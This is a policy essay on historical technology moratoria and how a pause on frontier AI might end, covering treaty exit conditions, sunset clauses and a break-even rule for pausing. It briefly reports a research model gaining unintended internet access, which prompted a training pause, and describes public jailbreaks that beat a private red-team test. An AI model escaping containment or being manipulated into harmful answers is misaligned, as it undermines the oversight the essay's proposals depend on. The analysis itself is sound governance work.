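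The other restraint that has held is the one on human reproductive cloning. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Within days President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people and asked private laboratories to hold off voluntarily. Dozens of countries passed bans. Congress never passed one, although the House of Representatives voted for a ban twice. A 2005 United Nations declaration against human cloning isn't binding. A small company claimed in 2002 that it had produced a cloned baby, but it never provided any proof.

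The bans on cloning people didn't stop scientists from learning about cloning. Companies clone pets and polo ponies, and in 2013 researchers in Oregon made cloned human embryos to obtain stem cells. In 2018 a Chinese team reported the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method, two healthy animals from 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers. That low success rate is a good reason not to try cloning people. Demand is also low, since infertile couples have other options. Cloning therefore shows that restraint can hold for 29 years in many countries when the danger remains and hardly anyone wants the product.

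### The AI pauses of 2026

Two short interruptions in 2026 come closest to direct evidence about AI. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

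The OpenAI pause barely counts as restraint in the sense used here, because a single company chose when to start and stop, and its rivals kept working. The Anthropic case concerned the use of finished models. We can't infer from either case how long a law against building frontier AI would last.

Both had lasting effects, however. OpenAI's frontier training now runs without live internet access. The government had said it was not creating a licensing requirement for AI models, but Lawfare's analysis calls the arrangement that has emerged a licensing system in practice. That arrangement is closer to Barnett's third route, in which building stays legal but officials gain the power to prevent it, than to the pause he fears governments would keep extending. So far, officials have used that power to delay models by weeks.

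### The cases side by side

The table lists these restraints and the earlier ones in the order they began. A dash means the restraint is still in force, at least for most of those it covers.

| Restraint | Began | Ended | Main influence on how long it lasted | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private overseas trade, Ming China | 1371 | 1567 | smuggling | history |
| Guns, Tokugawa Japan | 1600s | 1850s–60s | long peace, then foreign warships | history, and never a complete ban |
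| Nuclear tests by the US, UK and Soviet Union | 1958 | 1961 | Soviet resumption | 1963 treaty allows only underground tests |
| Biological weapons treaty | 1972 | – | taboo, doubtful military value | in force, without inspections |
| Civil supersonic flight over US land | 1973 | 2025 (repeal order) | noise, then quieter designs | no supersonic airliner in service |
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | 1974 | 1975 | agreement on containment | routine research |
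| Nuclear power in Sweden, Italy, Belgium, Taiwan and South Korea | 1980–2017 | 2010–2026 | energy needs, changes of government | only South Korea is building |
| Commercial whaling | 1986 | – | majority support, voting rule | in force, but three countries hunt |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | 1987 | – | good substitutes | in force |
| Fetal-tissue research, US funding | 1988 and 2019 | 1993 and 2021 | changes of president | new ban since January |
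| Nuclear explosions, US | 1992 | – | little to gain from testing | in force |
| Human reproductive cloning | 1997 | – | health risks, low demand | no confirmed birth |
| New genetically modified crops, EU | 1998 | 2004 | labeling rules, trade complaint | many imports, little farming |
| Landmine treaty | 1999 | – | threat from Russia | five countries left |
| Embryonic stem cells, US funding limits | 2001 | 2009 | change of president | 503 lines usable, no new ones |
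| Cluster munitions treaty | 2010 | – | threat from Russia | one country left |
| Nuclear power, Germany | 2011 | – | long-standing opposition | all plants closed |
| Outdoor solar geoengineering experiments | 2012 | – | protest, then a warming climate | small experiments under way |
| Gain-of-function research, US funding | 2014 | 2017 | new review procedure | new ban on funding |
| Trials of embryo editing, US | 2015 | – | yearly renewal | in force |
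| Gene-edited plants, EU | 2018 | – | slow legislation | looser rules from 2028 at the earliest |
| Two Anthropic models | June 12, 2026 | July 1, 2026 | government discretion | available again |
| OpenAI's most capable training runs | September 20, 2026 | October 1, 2026 | new containment | training continues |

Twelve of the 23 moratoria have ended, if Trump's order counts as the end of the supersonic ban. Another four are weakening, and seven are holding.

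Barnett's two groups look less distinct in this light. Before June 2025, the table would have listed supersonic flight among the restraints that held, and Italy's rejection of nuclear power ended in its 39th year. The restraints still in place are between 11 and 54 years old, about the age at which some others ended. Restraints that end also often leave rules behind. Scientists resumed most gene splicing after 1975, but the NIH safety guidelines that followed are still in force after nearly 50 years, though much loosened. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them with a policy that covers all biohazards.

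Very few of these restraints ended because the technology was proven safe. The recombinant DNA moratorium comes closest, but even there scientists resumed most of the work before the key safety experiment. More often, restraints ended because a new government took office, an enemy appeared, or doing without the technology became too expensive. An AI pause that people expect to last until researchers can prove AI safe could therefore end while the danger remains.

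None of the 23 moratoria clearly caused general stagnation. That is somewhat reassuring, but the sample is small. Even if each moratorium independently had a 12% chance of causing stagnation, there would be about a one in twenty chance that none of the 23 did. The worry is also specifically about restraints that outlast their reasons, and only some of these did.

### How researchers choose their cases

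Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has compiled a larger list of about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a technology. He said that many needed much more analysis, and gave each a subjective rating of how strong the restraint was and how well it might carry over to AI.

*Paths Untaken* (2022), Maas's Verfassungsblog essay on the project, gives a sample of cases. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never got past the planning stage. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that they had considered or begun. A Soviet committee stopped an early version of the internet. In England, nobody built mechanized sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, which shows that a mistaken belief in a ban can be enough to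 hold back a technology.

Maas thinks such lists probably undercount restraint. Historians write less about weapons that nobody built, and sometimes no record of them survives. Historians may also assume that a government dropped a project because it would never have worked, when the government was actually worried about the risks.

It is just as easy to make the opposite error and see restraint in cases that have other explanations. Maas's sample includes the flying shuttle, a weaving device that went uninvented for five thousand years because nobody thought of it, not because anyone decided against it. The sample also includes electric cars, which he says lost out in the early 1900s because buyers saw gasoline cars as more masculine, but gasoline cars also went much farther without stopping. A third case is a 250-year Japanese ban on firearms, although Japanese villages were full of guns.

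The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, uses a stricter test. A case qualifies only if someone could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but gave it up because it would harm others. This excludes the flying shuttle and any technology that was merely unprofitable. By October 2023, Heninger had completed three case studies for the project, on geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

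AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at about a thousandth of the cost. Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but the first such trial began only after regulators had approved several vaccines. The report's main uncertainty is whether anyone could have profited from these gains. A country that cooled the planet would share the benefit with every other country, and a vaccine maker could sell all its doses even without such trials. If nobody stood to get rich, the incentive to pursue these technologies was much weaker than the total benefits imply.

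AI Impacts expected the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. Microsoft had just invested $10 billion in OpenAI when the AI Impacts report came out. Maas also found that AI lacks some features that had helped restraint in the past, such as a long and uncertain development path with no products to sell along the way, or control by a single institution.

The AI Impacts cases have their own selection problem as evidence of how long restraint lasts. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* records all three as continuing "to Present," but a project that looks for technologies people are still resisting will naturally find restraints that haven't ended. Since 2023, Italy has passed its nuclear law and outdoor geoengineering experiments have resumed. Norms can also give way suddenly. One of the studies reports that climate scientists treated geoengineering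 research as taboo until a prominent colleague broke the taboo in 2006, and that the number of papers grew more than twentyfold within two years.

A list of current restraints makes restraint look more durable than it usually is, because a 50-year ban is 50 times as likely to be in force on any given day as a one-year pause. A list of famous past cases is distorted in other ways, because people forget brief pauses that ended quietly and pauses that were requested but never happened, such as the six-month AI pause proposed in 2023.

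### What fifty years of records can't settle

Excluding AI, the modern cases in the table include about 13 endings in 475 combined years of restraint. This counts each country's nuclear policy separately and treats the treaties that are losing members as still in force. The resulting rate is 2.7% a year, at which half of all restraints would end within about 25 years. This estimate is crude because four of the 13 endings were nuclear reversals since 2022 with overlapping causes, and a different choice of cases would change the rate a lot.

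A lower rate gives the worry more room. If bans end at a constant rate *h*, the share still in force after *t* years is

e^(−*ht*)

If moratoria end at a constant rate *h* of 1% a year, half of them last at least 69 years, and about 1 in 22,000 lasts at least a thousand. On this assumption, extremely long bans are extremely rare and permanent ones are impossible, because a constant chance of ending means that every ban eventually ends.

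But the assumption of a single constant rate does all the work. Suppose instead that one ban in ten never ends, and that the rest end at 1.15% a year. The share still in force would then be:

| Years since the ban began | All bans end at 1% a year | One in ten never ends, the rest end at 1.15% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90.5% | 90.2% |
| 25 | 77.9% | 77.5% |
| 50 | 60.7% | 60.6% |
| 100 | 36.8% | 38.5% |
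| 200 | 13.5% | 19.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 10.0% |

The two columns are nearly identical for the first fifty years. Someone who followed 100 bans for 25 years would expect 78 to survive under either column, and chance would typically shift that count by about four. Even with a century of records, telling the columns apart with reasonable confidence would take roughly 3,000 bans. Maas has 160 candidates, and most modern restraints are less than a century old.

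In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed another method, which uses only how long a thing has lasted so far and assumes that we are observing it at a random moment in its lifetime. By his rule, a ban that is 50 years old has a chance of 50/(50 + 1,000), or 1 in 21, of lasting another thousand years. The constant rate in the first column gives the same ban 1 chance in 22,000, and the mixture in the second gives it 1 in 6. The highest and lowest of these estimates differ by a factor of more than 3,000, and fifty years of observation are not enough to show which is right. A firm view about permanence must therefore rest on something else, such as a belief about whether rivals would remain outside the ban.

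### How different a ban on frontier AI would be

Averages from past cases are useful only if the next case resembles those cases. The AI ban that people fear most would cover the whole world, have strong enforcement and forbid something extremely profitable. Hardly any past restraint combined all three. Countries enforced their national bans on nuclear power, but companies could build reactors across the border. Nearly every country has joined the biological weapons treaty, but it has no inspectors. Nearly every country has also joined the 1993 chemical weapons treaty, and its inspectors watched the destruction of every declared stockpile, but nerve gas offered little profit.

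Among past moratoria, the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals comes closest to a worldwide halt to a profitable technology. Every country has joined it. In 2018, scientists who monitor the atmosphere reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising again, years after production had supposedly ended. Investigators traced much of the increase to factories in eastern China that used it to make insulating foam. The Chinese government cracked down and emissions fell. Some manufacturers had cheated to save a little money, even though legal substitutes were available, and the cheating was discovered because anyone could measure the gas in the air. A secret AI training run gives off nothing as distinctive, and its developers may have no comparable substitute.

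High profits should make an AI ban shorter than past moratoria, while worldwide coverage and strict enforcement should make it longer. It is unclear from past cases which effect would be stronger, because none of them combined the two at full strength. AI Impacts argues that two nuclear plants are about twice as dangerous as one, so an imperfect restraint on reactors still does some good, but a single AI system might endanger everyone. An AI ban that held as well as the nuclear ones did could therefore remain in force and still fail at its purpose.

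## How to write an end into a restraint

Most past restraints ended when politics changed, and few specified how they would end. The people drafting a pause on frontier AI could decide in advance what would have to be true before it was relaxed, and who would judge.

### How treaties end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for models in nine treaties on weapons and the environment. None sets criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has done its job. Their exit terms mostly cover a country that wants to leave early. A few treaties have an end date, but that date doesn't depend on whether the danger has passed.

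| Treaty | Intended duration | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | at least until the end of 1936 | Japan gave notice, and the treaty lapsed |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then a decision | extended indefinitely in 1995; North Korea left |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | unlimited | the United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | unlimited | nobody has left |
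| Vienna Convention, 1985, and Montreal Protocol, 1987, on ozone | no end date | nobody has left |
| START, on American and Soviet nuclear arms, 1991 | 15 years | expired; its successor, New START, expired in 2026 |
| Paris Agreement on climate, 2015 | no end date | the United States has left twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | unlimited | nobody has left, but no nuclear power joined |

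The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty first agreed to it for 25 years, then made it permanent. People fear that an AI pause would become permanent in the same way. But the treaty was still needed when it was extended, because the danger of nuclear weapons hadn't passed. New START failed because its limits ended too early, while the United States and Russia still had thousands of warheads.

Under the general law of treaties, the parties to a treaty can always agree to dissolve it, even if it has no provision for ending, and in rare cases a country can leave because circumstances have fundamentally changed. Finke thinks the second route might apply if a country outside an AI agreement came close to overtaking its members.

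### Four tests for an exit condition

Finke imagines an agreement in which China and the members of NATO cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. Relaxing the agreement would mean raising the cap, probably in steps. Finke judges possible exit conditions by four tests, in this order of importance:

- **Accuracy:** whether meeting the condition really shows that the danger has been dealt with, even when companies are trying to satisfy it on paper and opponents of AI are trying to block it.
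- **Sovereignty:** whether governments keep enough freedom that they won't be tempted to cheat.
- **Verifiability:** whether everyone can tell if the condition has been met.
- **Precedent:** whether something similar has worked before.

| Exit condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | medium | low | high | medium |
| Fixed time limit | low | medium | high | high |
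| A country may leave after extraordinary events | low | high | low | medium |
| No AI-related incidents | medium | medium | high | low |
| Creation of a single global AI project | medium | low | high | low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | high | medium | medium | low |
| Conditions to be written later | not graded | high | not graded | medium |

The grades are one researcher's judgment, but they show why an exit is hard to draft. Anyone can check whether an end date has passed, but the date doesn't measure the danger. People care about progress in safety, and there is no agreed way to measure it.

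Finke describes a test that could serve as a condition for ending a restraint. An AI developer paid people to spend about 3,000 hours in total trying to trick a protected system into giving harmful answers. None of them got harmful answers to every question in the test. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that used the private test as its exit condition would have relaxed the limits on a system that the public could soon defeat.

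Requiring a period without incidents before lifting a ban has other problems. One database lists 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. At that rate, the ban would never end, and someone who wanted it to continue could cause an incident on purpose. Even a long period without incidents would show only that the permitted systems were safe, not that the more capable ones that followed would be.

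Governments could also let a council of experts decide whether to end the agreement. Finke suggests asking the council whether ending it would substantially raise the chance of catastrophe over the next 25 years. But governments might weigh unemployment or rogue AI differently from the experts and refuse to be bound by the answer. The council could instead judge whether researchers had solved a published list of problems, as mathematicians do with the Millennium Prize Problems. This would be easier to check, but it would work only if the list contained the right problems.

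It also matters who can satisfy the condition. If an agreement could end only once a particular country had joined a global AI project, that country could keep the limits in place by staying out. California's ban on new reactors has a similar flaw, because it ends only once the federal government approves a way to dispose of nuclear waste.

### Five years to write the conditions

Finke recommends a five-year cap. During that time, a new international organization would propose conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

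The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer committed countries to research first and left binding limits for later. AI moves too fast for that, so Finke would impose limits first and set the exit conditions later. By then, governments would also have seen how the limits affected safety research.

Finke would let a member leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, and members should have time to stay ahead of an outsider building one. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

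This plan is much less likely to become permanent than an open-ended ban, because it continues only if the parties agree. But if every party had to consent, a single government could end the whole agreement by rejecting the proposed conditions and refusing the extension. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could decide instead.

A cap on computing power alone also slows AI progress less than it appears to, as Finke acknowledges, because better methods get more out of the same computing power. If the amount needed for a given result kept halving every eight months, a training run at the cap after five years could achieve what would have taken about 180 times as much computing power at the start. AI would keep improving throughout the pause, which should reassure people who fear stagnation but worry those who wanted time for safety research to catch up.

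### A draft agreement with no end date

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has published a far stricter proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China.

The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need none. The draft would limit further training of existing models to 10^23 operations.

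Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be of little use to someone trying to cheat.

The draft also restricts research that would make general AI more capable or much cheaper to train, let developers spread training across many hidden sites, or produce better AI chips.

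People could keep using existing AI. Research on applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate models would remain legal as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general. A technical body could grant exemptions for safety tests, self-driving cars and medical technology, even above the 10^24 limit. These exemptions should spare other fields much of the harm. The limits on chips are more worrying because other scientists need chips too, and the two lead governments could also cap how many the world makes each year.

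MIRI's *Summary* presents the agreement as a way to gain time for research into the safe design of superhuman minds, so it is meant to be temporary. But its duration is unlimited, and none of the fifteen articles contains an exit condition. In the accompanying report, Scher and colleagues suggest some: a field of safety research with years of success behind it, agreement that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious global AI project under international monitoring. World leaders could add others, such as a solution to mass unemployment.

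Under the draft, a review conference would meet every three years, but it couldn't change anything without the Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. Both would have to agree to relax the limits, so either could keep them in place. The draft includes one safeguard against limits that only tighten. The head of the technical body can change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

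*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, proposes a similar ban but a different council, with 15 members who would make most decisions by majority vote. On paper, eight countries could therefore relax the limits even if both the United States and China objected.

Under the MIRI draft, a country could withdraw on 12 months' notice but would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could sabotage or bomb its facilities. Withdrawal would therefore do little to restart AI development. These terms make sense if one superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, but they prevent the competition that has ended many other restraints.

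Scher and colleagues considered a shorter pause. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and that an open-ended agreement lets governments end the halt earlier if they later decide a shorter one is acceptable. That argument assumes a halt is easy to shorten, which people who worry about permanence doubt. Their doubt seems reasonable when two rival governments each have a veto.

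### Consensus, public support and moving limits

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates.

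The statement sets two minimum conditions for lifting the ban, but it doesn't require governments to lift it once both are met. It also doesn't specify who counts as a scientist, how broad a consensus has to be, or which country's public has to agree. These gaps are normal in a statement of a few lines, but a treaty would have to fill them.

Consensus may be a long way off. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from AI that outperforms people at every task. Public support for building superintelligence may be no closer. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the organizers' polling, in which 64% agreed with the statement and only 5% supported the status quo.

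If lifting a restraint requires both scientific consensus and public support, the lack of either one keeps it in place. Genetically modified crops in Europe had something close to scientific consensus but lacked public support. Requiring public support is still reasonable when the risk falls on everyone. Carlsmith cautions against requiring formal proof or near-total consensus, because the world faces other catastrophic risks while it waits.

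OpenAI's leaders have proposed limits that would change over time. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki suggested in November 2026 that the whole industry adopt limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten predicts the next word with as much uncertainty, on average, as a choice among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity.

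A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues both for building smarter AI and for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase in capability. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety methods grows and as people become more capable.

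This approach avoids a single, large decision about whether to end a ban, but one of its justifications might never go away. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one that wants what its makers intended, if it were far beyond their understanding. Better safety research wouldn't remove that concern. If people's abilities improved slowly, the limit might rise slowly too, as long as developers complied with it.

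Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of the rival company Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Using it would also push companies toward reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. That can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. In Finke's terms, perplexity might be verifiable but inaccurate, and if Kaplan is right that it is easy to game, it might not be very verifiable either.

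### Approving new work without giving away secrets

Every way to end a restraint, except letting the limits lapse, requires someone to judge whether a particular system is safe enough to build. Carlsmith calls this greenlighting and thinks it could be one of the hardest parts of an agreement between rivals.

Within one country, the procedure is familiar. A company that wants to build a more powerful AI system would submit a safety case to a regulator: a detailed argument, backed by evidence, that the system will be safe. The safety case would contain trade secrets, but the regulator doesn't build AI and can punish its own employees for leaking them, so companies could keep competing, as aircraft makers do.

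The United States and China have no such neutral party. If an American laboratory had to explain its methods to an international body, the American government would assume that some of the body's staff were working for China. Any leak would give China the new methods. It could also help secret projects that evade the agreement, and so shorten the time the restraint could work.

Carlsmith considers a few ways around this, none of them very good. The countries could share all their methods, but the leader would give up its advantage. They could stop everything, with no process for approving new work, which would be simpler but would leave the pause without an orderly end. Or AI systems might evaluate a safety case and report only the verdict, if both sides trusted them.

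Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem, because they may need to confirm that a warhead is real without learning how it works. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to compare a warhead with a trusted one by passing neutrons through both. If the two match, that is all the inspectors learn. This wouldn't be enough for frontier AI, since a safety case has to explain why something new is safe, and there would be no trusted original to compare it with.

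The MIRI draft avoids some of the difficulty by allowing only approved methods in monitored training runs. Developers would have to show inspectors all their code and data, but these should contain few new secrets. The difficulty would return as soon as a country wanted to exceed the limits with a method of its own.

Carlsmith favors standards that apply again at each new level of AI capability, rather than a single pause after which the race resumes. He wants developers to have a realistic way to meet those standards. Governments could also adjust them if secret projects were catching up, because holding back a careful developer does less good when a careless one is about to overtake it.

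### What happens to sunset clauses

Carlsmith mentions sunset clauses as one way to keep a powerful new authority from entrenching itself. Governments have long experience with them, though mostly in other areas.

In 1976 Colorado passed a law that closed regulatory agencies on set dates unless legislators renewed them. Within five years, 35 other states had passed sunset laws. Common Cause, the campaign group that had promoted the idea, looked at about 1,500 reviews in 1982. Roughly a fifth had ended with the agency closing, about a third had led to changes, and just under half had left the agency much as it was. Many of the agencies that closed were minor boards. The reviews took up a lot of legislators' time, and the political scientist Richard Kearney found that a dozen states had repealed or suspended their laws by 1990.

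The federal record is worse. Under a 1976 law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have kept renewing the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979. The law also requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but Congress held no votes for more than forty years. Expiry dates on spending programs are often just as weak. In 2024 Congress gave more than $500 billion to programs whose authorization had expired.

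Individual laws with end dates have had very different fates:

| Law | First term | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British emergency powers against terrorism, 1974 | 6 months | renewed until a permanent law replaced them in 2001 |
| US ban on guns that metal detectors can't find, 1988 | 10 years | renewed every time |
| US ban on assault weapons, 1994 | 10 years | expired in 2004 |
| US moratorium on taxing internet access, 1998 | 3 years | extended repeatedly, permanent since 2016 |
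| Sixteen US surveillance powers, 2001 | 4 years | 14 became permanent in 2006, and the other two lapsed in 2020 |
| Canadian powers of preventive arrest and compelled testimony, 2001 | 5 years | expired in 2007, restored in 2013 |

These are well-known cases, not a representative sample, so they can't show how often sunset clauses work. The gun-detection law is the closest to a restraint on a technology. The Senate renewed it in 2013, on the day it was due to expire, without a recorded vote and after a proposal to update it for 3D-printed guns had failed.

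In Idaho, a routine renewal turned into a real review. The state's administrative rules expire every year, and for decades the legislature renewed nearly all of them together. In 2019 the two chambers disagreed and adjourned without renewing them. More than 8,000 pages of rules were about to lapse, so the governor had agencies decide which ones to keep. By the end of the year the state had, by its own count, cut or simplified most of them.

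Australia got a serious review without such an accident. In 2002 it banned the cloning of human embryos, even for research, and required an independent committee to review the law within three years. The committee, led by the retired judge John Lockhart, held hearings around the country and recommended allowing cloned embryos for research while keeping the ban on cloning people. The government was reluctant, but members of parliament voted according to conscience, and in 2006 the change passed the Senate by 34 to 32.

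France also reviews its bioethics laws on a schedule. The revisions due in 1999, 2009 and 2018 came in 2004, 2011 and 2021. The old rules stayed in effect in the meantime, so the delays did not force anyone to act.

In these cases a deadline mattered most when legislators considered the rule by itself and some were willing to let it lapse. An AI pause with an expiry date in an annual budget would probably be renewed out of habit, as the American ban on clinical embryo editing has been. A separate vote after an independent, public review would be more likely to produce a decision, though not necessarily the right one.

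### Waiting out a pause

Some people who want a pause to work also oppose a fixed end date. If AI developers are confident that the pause won't be renewed, Finke points out, they can spend it preparing to move quickly when it ends. Lobbyists can also time their campaigns to the end date.

Between the world wars, Japan prepared for the end of naval treaty limits while they were still in force. Treaties that expired at the end of 1936 limited how many cruisers with eight-inch guns it could have. Japan built its Mogami-class cruisers with smaller guns, on mountings designed so that it could later fit bigger ones. It fitted the bigger guns in 1939 and 1940, after the treaties had expired. It had also started designing the giant battleship Yamato in 1934.

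An uncertain end date would make it more expensive to prepare for the end of a pause. Suppose that AI chips become outdated in four years. A company that knows a pause will end in exactly five years can buy its chips in the final year and use them all. If the pause instead has a 20% chance of ending each year, chips bought now have a 41% chance of becoming outdated before the company can use them. But people who fear a permanent halt want to avoid an uncertain end date. Inspectors could reduce the need for one by tracking chips and limiting stockpiles.

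The more serious objection is that the pause may end while the danger remains. Ten years after Congress banned assault weapons, it let the ban expire, although polls showed that most Americans wanted to keep it. If AI limits lapsed in the same way and the resulting systems were as dangerous as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, there would be no chance to restore the limits.

Much therefore depends on what happens if nobody acts. In 2018, nine countries and the European Union agreed not to fish commercially in the central Arctic Ocean until scientists understood it better. The ban took effect in 2021 and lasts 16 years, then renews automatically every five years unless even one member objects. Members could easily accept this rule because nobody was fishing there yet. The same rule in an agreement on frontier AI would let any member restart the race.

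The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a more gradual solution for emergency powers in 2004. A simple majority of legislators could approve them for a short time, but each renewal would need more votes, rising to 60%, 70% and finally 80%. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which every extension of a state of emergency after the first needs a 60% vote. Under Ackerman's rule, 21 members of a 100-member treaty could eventually end the restraint. The rule works well for emergencies that fade, but the danger from AI could grow as chips and methods improve, so the limits might become hardest to renew when they were most needed.

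## Weighing a halt that never ends against the risk of going ahead

Careful drafting can make a permanent halt less likely, but it can't rule one out. Anyone deciding whether to pause frontier AI therefore has to weigh the risk that the pause never ends against the risk that going ahead kills everyone.

### A break-even rule

Let *a* be the chance that going ahead with superintelligence now ends in a catastrophe that kills everyone. Let *b* be the lower chance if developers go ahead after a pause, and *s* the chance that the pause never ends. Count success as worth 1 and extinction as worth 0, and suppose for the moment that a permanent halt is also worth 0. Going ahead now is then worth 1 − a on average, and pausing is worth (1 − s)(1 − b), so pausing is better when

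s < (a − b) / (1 − b)

If a pause would cut the risk from 20% to 10%, it is worth having as long as the chance that it never ends is below 11%.

Most people would rather live under a permanent halt than die in a catastrophe, so the halt should be worth something. If it keeps a fraction *v* of the value of success, the limit becomes (a − b)/(1 − b − v). With *v* at a fifth, the 11% rises to 14%. Other assumptions give very different limits:

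| Risk now | Risk after a pause | Limit on *s* if a permanent halt is worth nothing | If it is worth a fifth of success | If it is worth half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 19% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 10% | 11% | 14% | 25% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% | 45% | no limit |
| 95% | 50% | 90% | no limit | no limit |

"No limit" means that even a certain permanent halt would be at least as good as going ahead now.

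When the risk from AI is low or moderate, the highest acceptable chance of a pause becoming permanent depends mostly on how much the pause reduces that risk. Someone who puts the risk at 20% but expects a pause to remove only one percentage point of it should be almost as wary of permanence as someone who puts the risk at 2% and expects the same reduction.

Nobody has a good estimate of *s*. Barnett's estimate of 10 to 50% was for an open-ended delay of more than ten years, which could still end, and the record of past bans is too short to show how many will never end. If 30% of pauses became open-ended and a tenth of those never ended, *s* would be 3%. That is low enough to justify a pause that halves a 20% risk, but too high to justify one that reduces the risk by only one percentage point.

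A pause might also show that nobody can make superintelligence safe. Holly Elmore, who organizes protests for a pause, told Alexander in an email he printed with *Pause For Thought* that he should take this possibility more seriously. Under the break-even rule, this discovery has value only if life without superintelligence has value. Suppose the 20% risk means there is a one in five chance that superintelligence is certain to kill everyone, and that otherwise it is harmless. If a pause only revealed which was true, people would go ahead in the harmless case, where they would have survived anyway, and halt forever in the deadly one. They would gain nothing from the pause if a permanent halt is worth nothing. If a permanent halt is worth a fifth as much as success, the pause is worth having as long as the chance of it wrongly becoming permanent is below about 6%.

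### What the rule leaves out

The rule leaves out every other danger during the pause. If a pause lasts 20 years and each year brings a 0.1% chance that a war or an engineered pandemic destroys civilization, the total risk is about 2%, which lowers the 11% limit to about 9%. A total risk of 5% would lower the limit to 6%. Bostrom argues that these dangers are likely to grow, and that a superintelligence with the right goals could help people avoid wars and counter new bioweapons.

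The rule also ignores deaths during the delay. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom expects superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse aging. If he is right, many of these people would die because of a pause. Far fewer would if superintelligence can't do these things or takes decades to.

The pause itself could also do harm. Bostrom lists several ways it could backfire. For example, it could cause a recession that makes people more hostile to one another, or it could come too early and leave people unwilling to try again when a pause would help. One reader replied that many of these harms come from pauses that fail, and that a successful one would avoid them. But governments can't be sure that a pause will succeed when they attempt it, so *b* has to be an average over successful and failed attempts. If half of all attempts cut the risk to 10% and the other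 half raised it to 25%, perhaps by letting careless developers take the lead, the average would be 17.5%, and the limit on *s* would fall from 11% to about 3%.

Finally, the rule treats extinction as the worst possible result. Another reader pointed out that superintelligence could also leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever controls it. If a pause makes such servitude less likely, anyone who considers it worse than extinction has more reason to pause than the table suggests.

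### If only people alive today count

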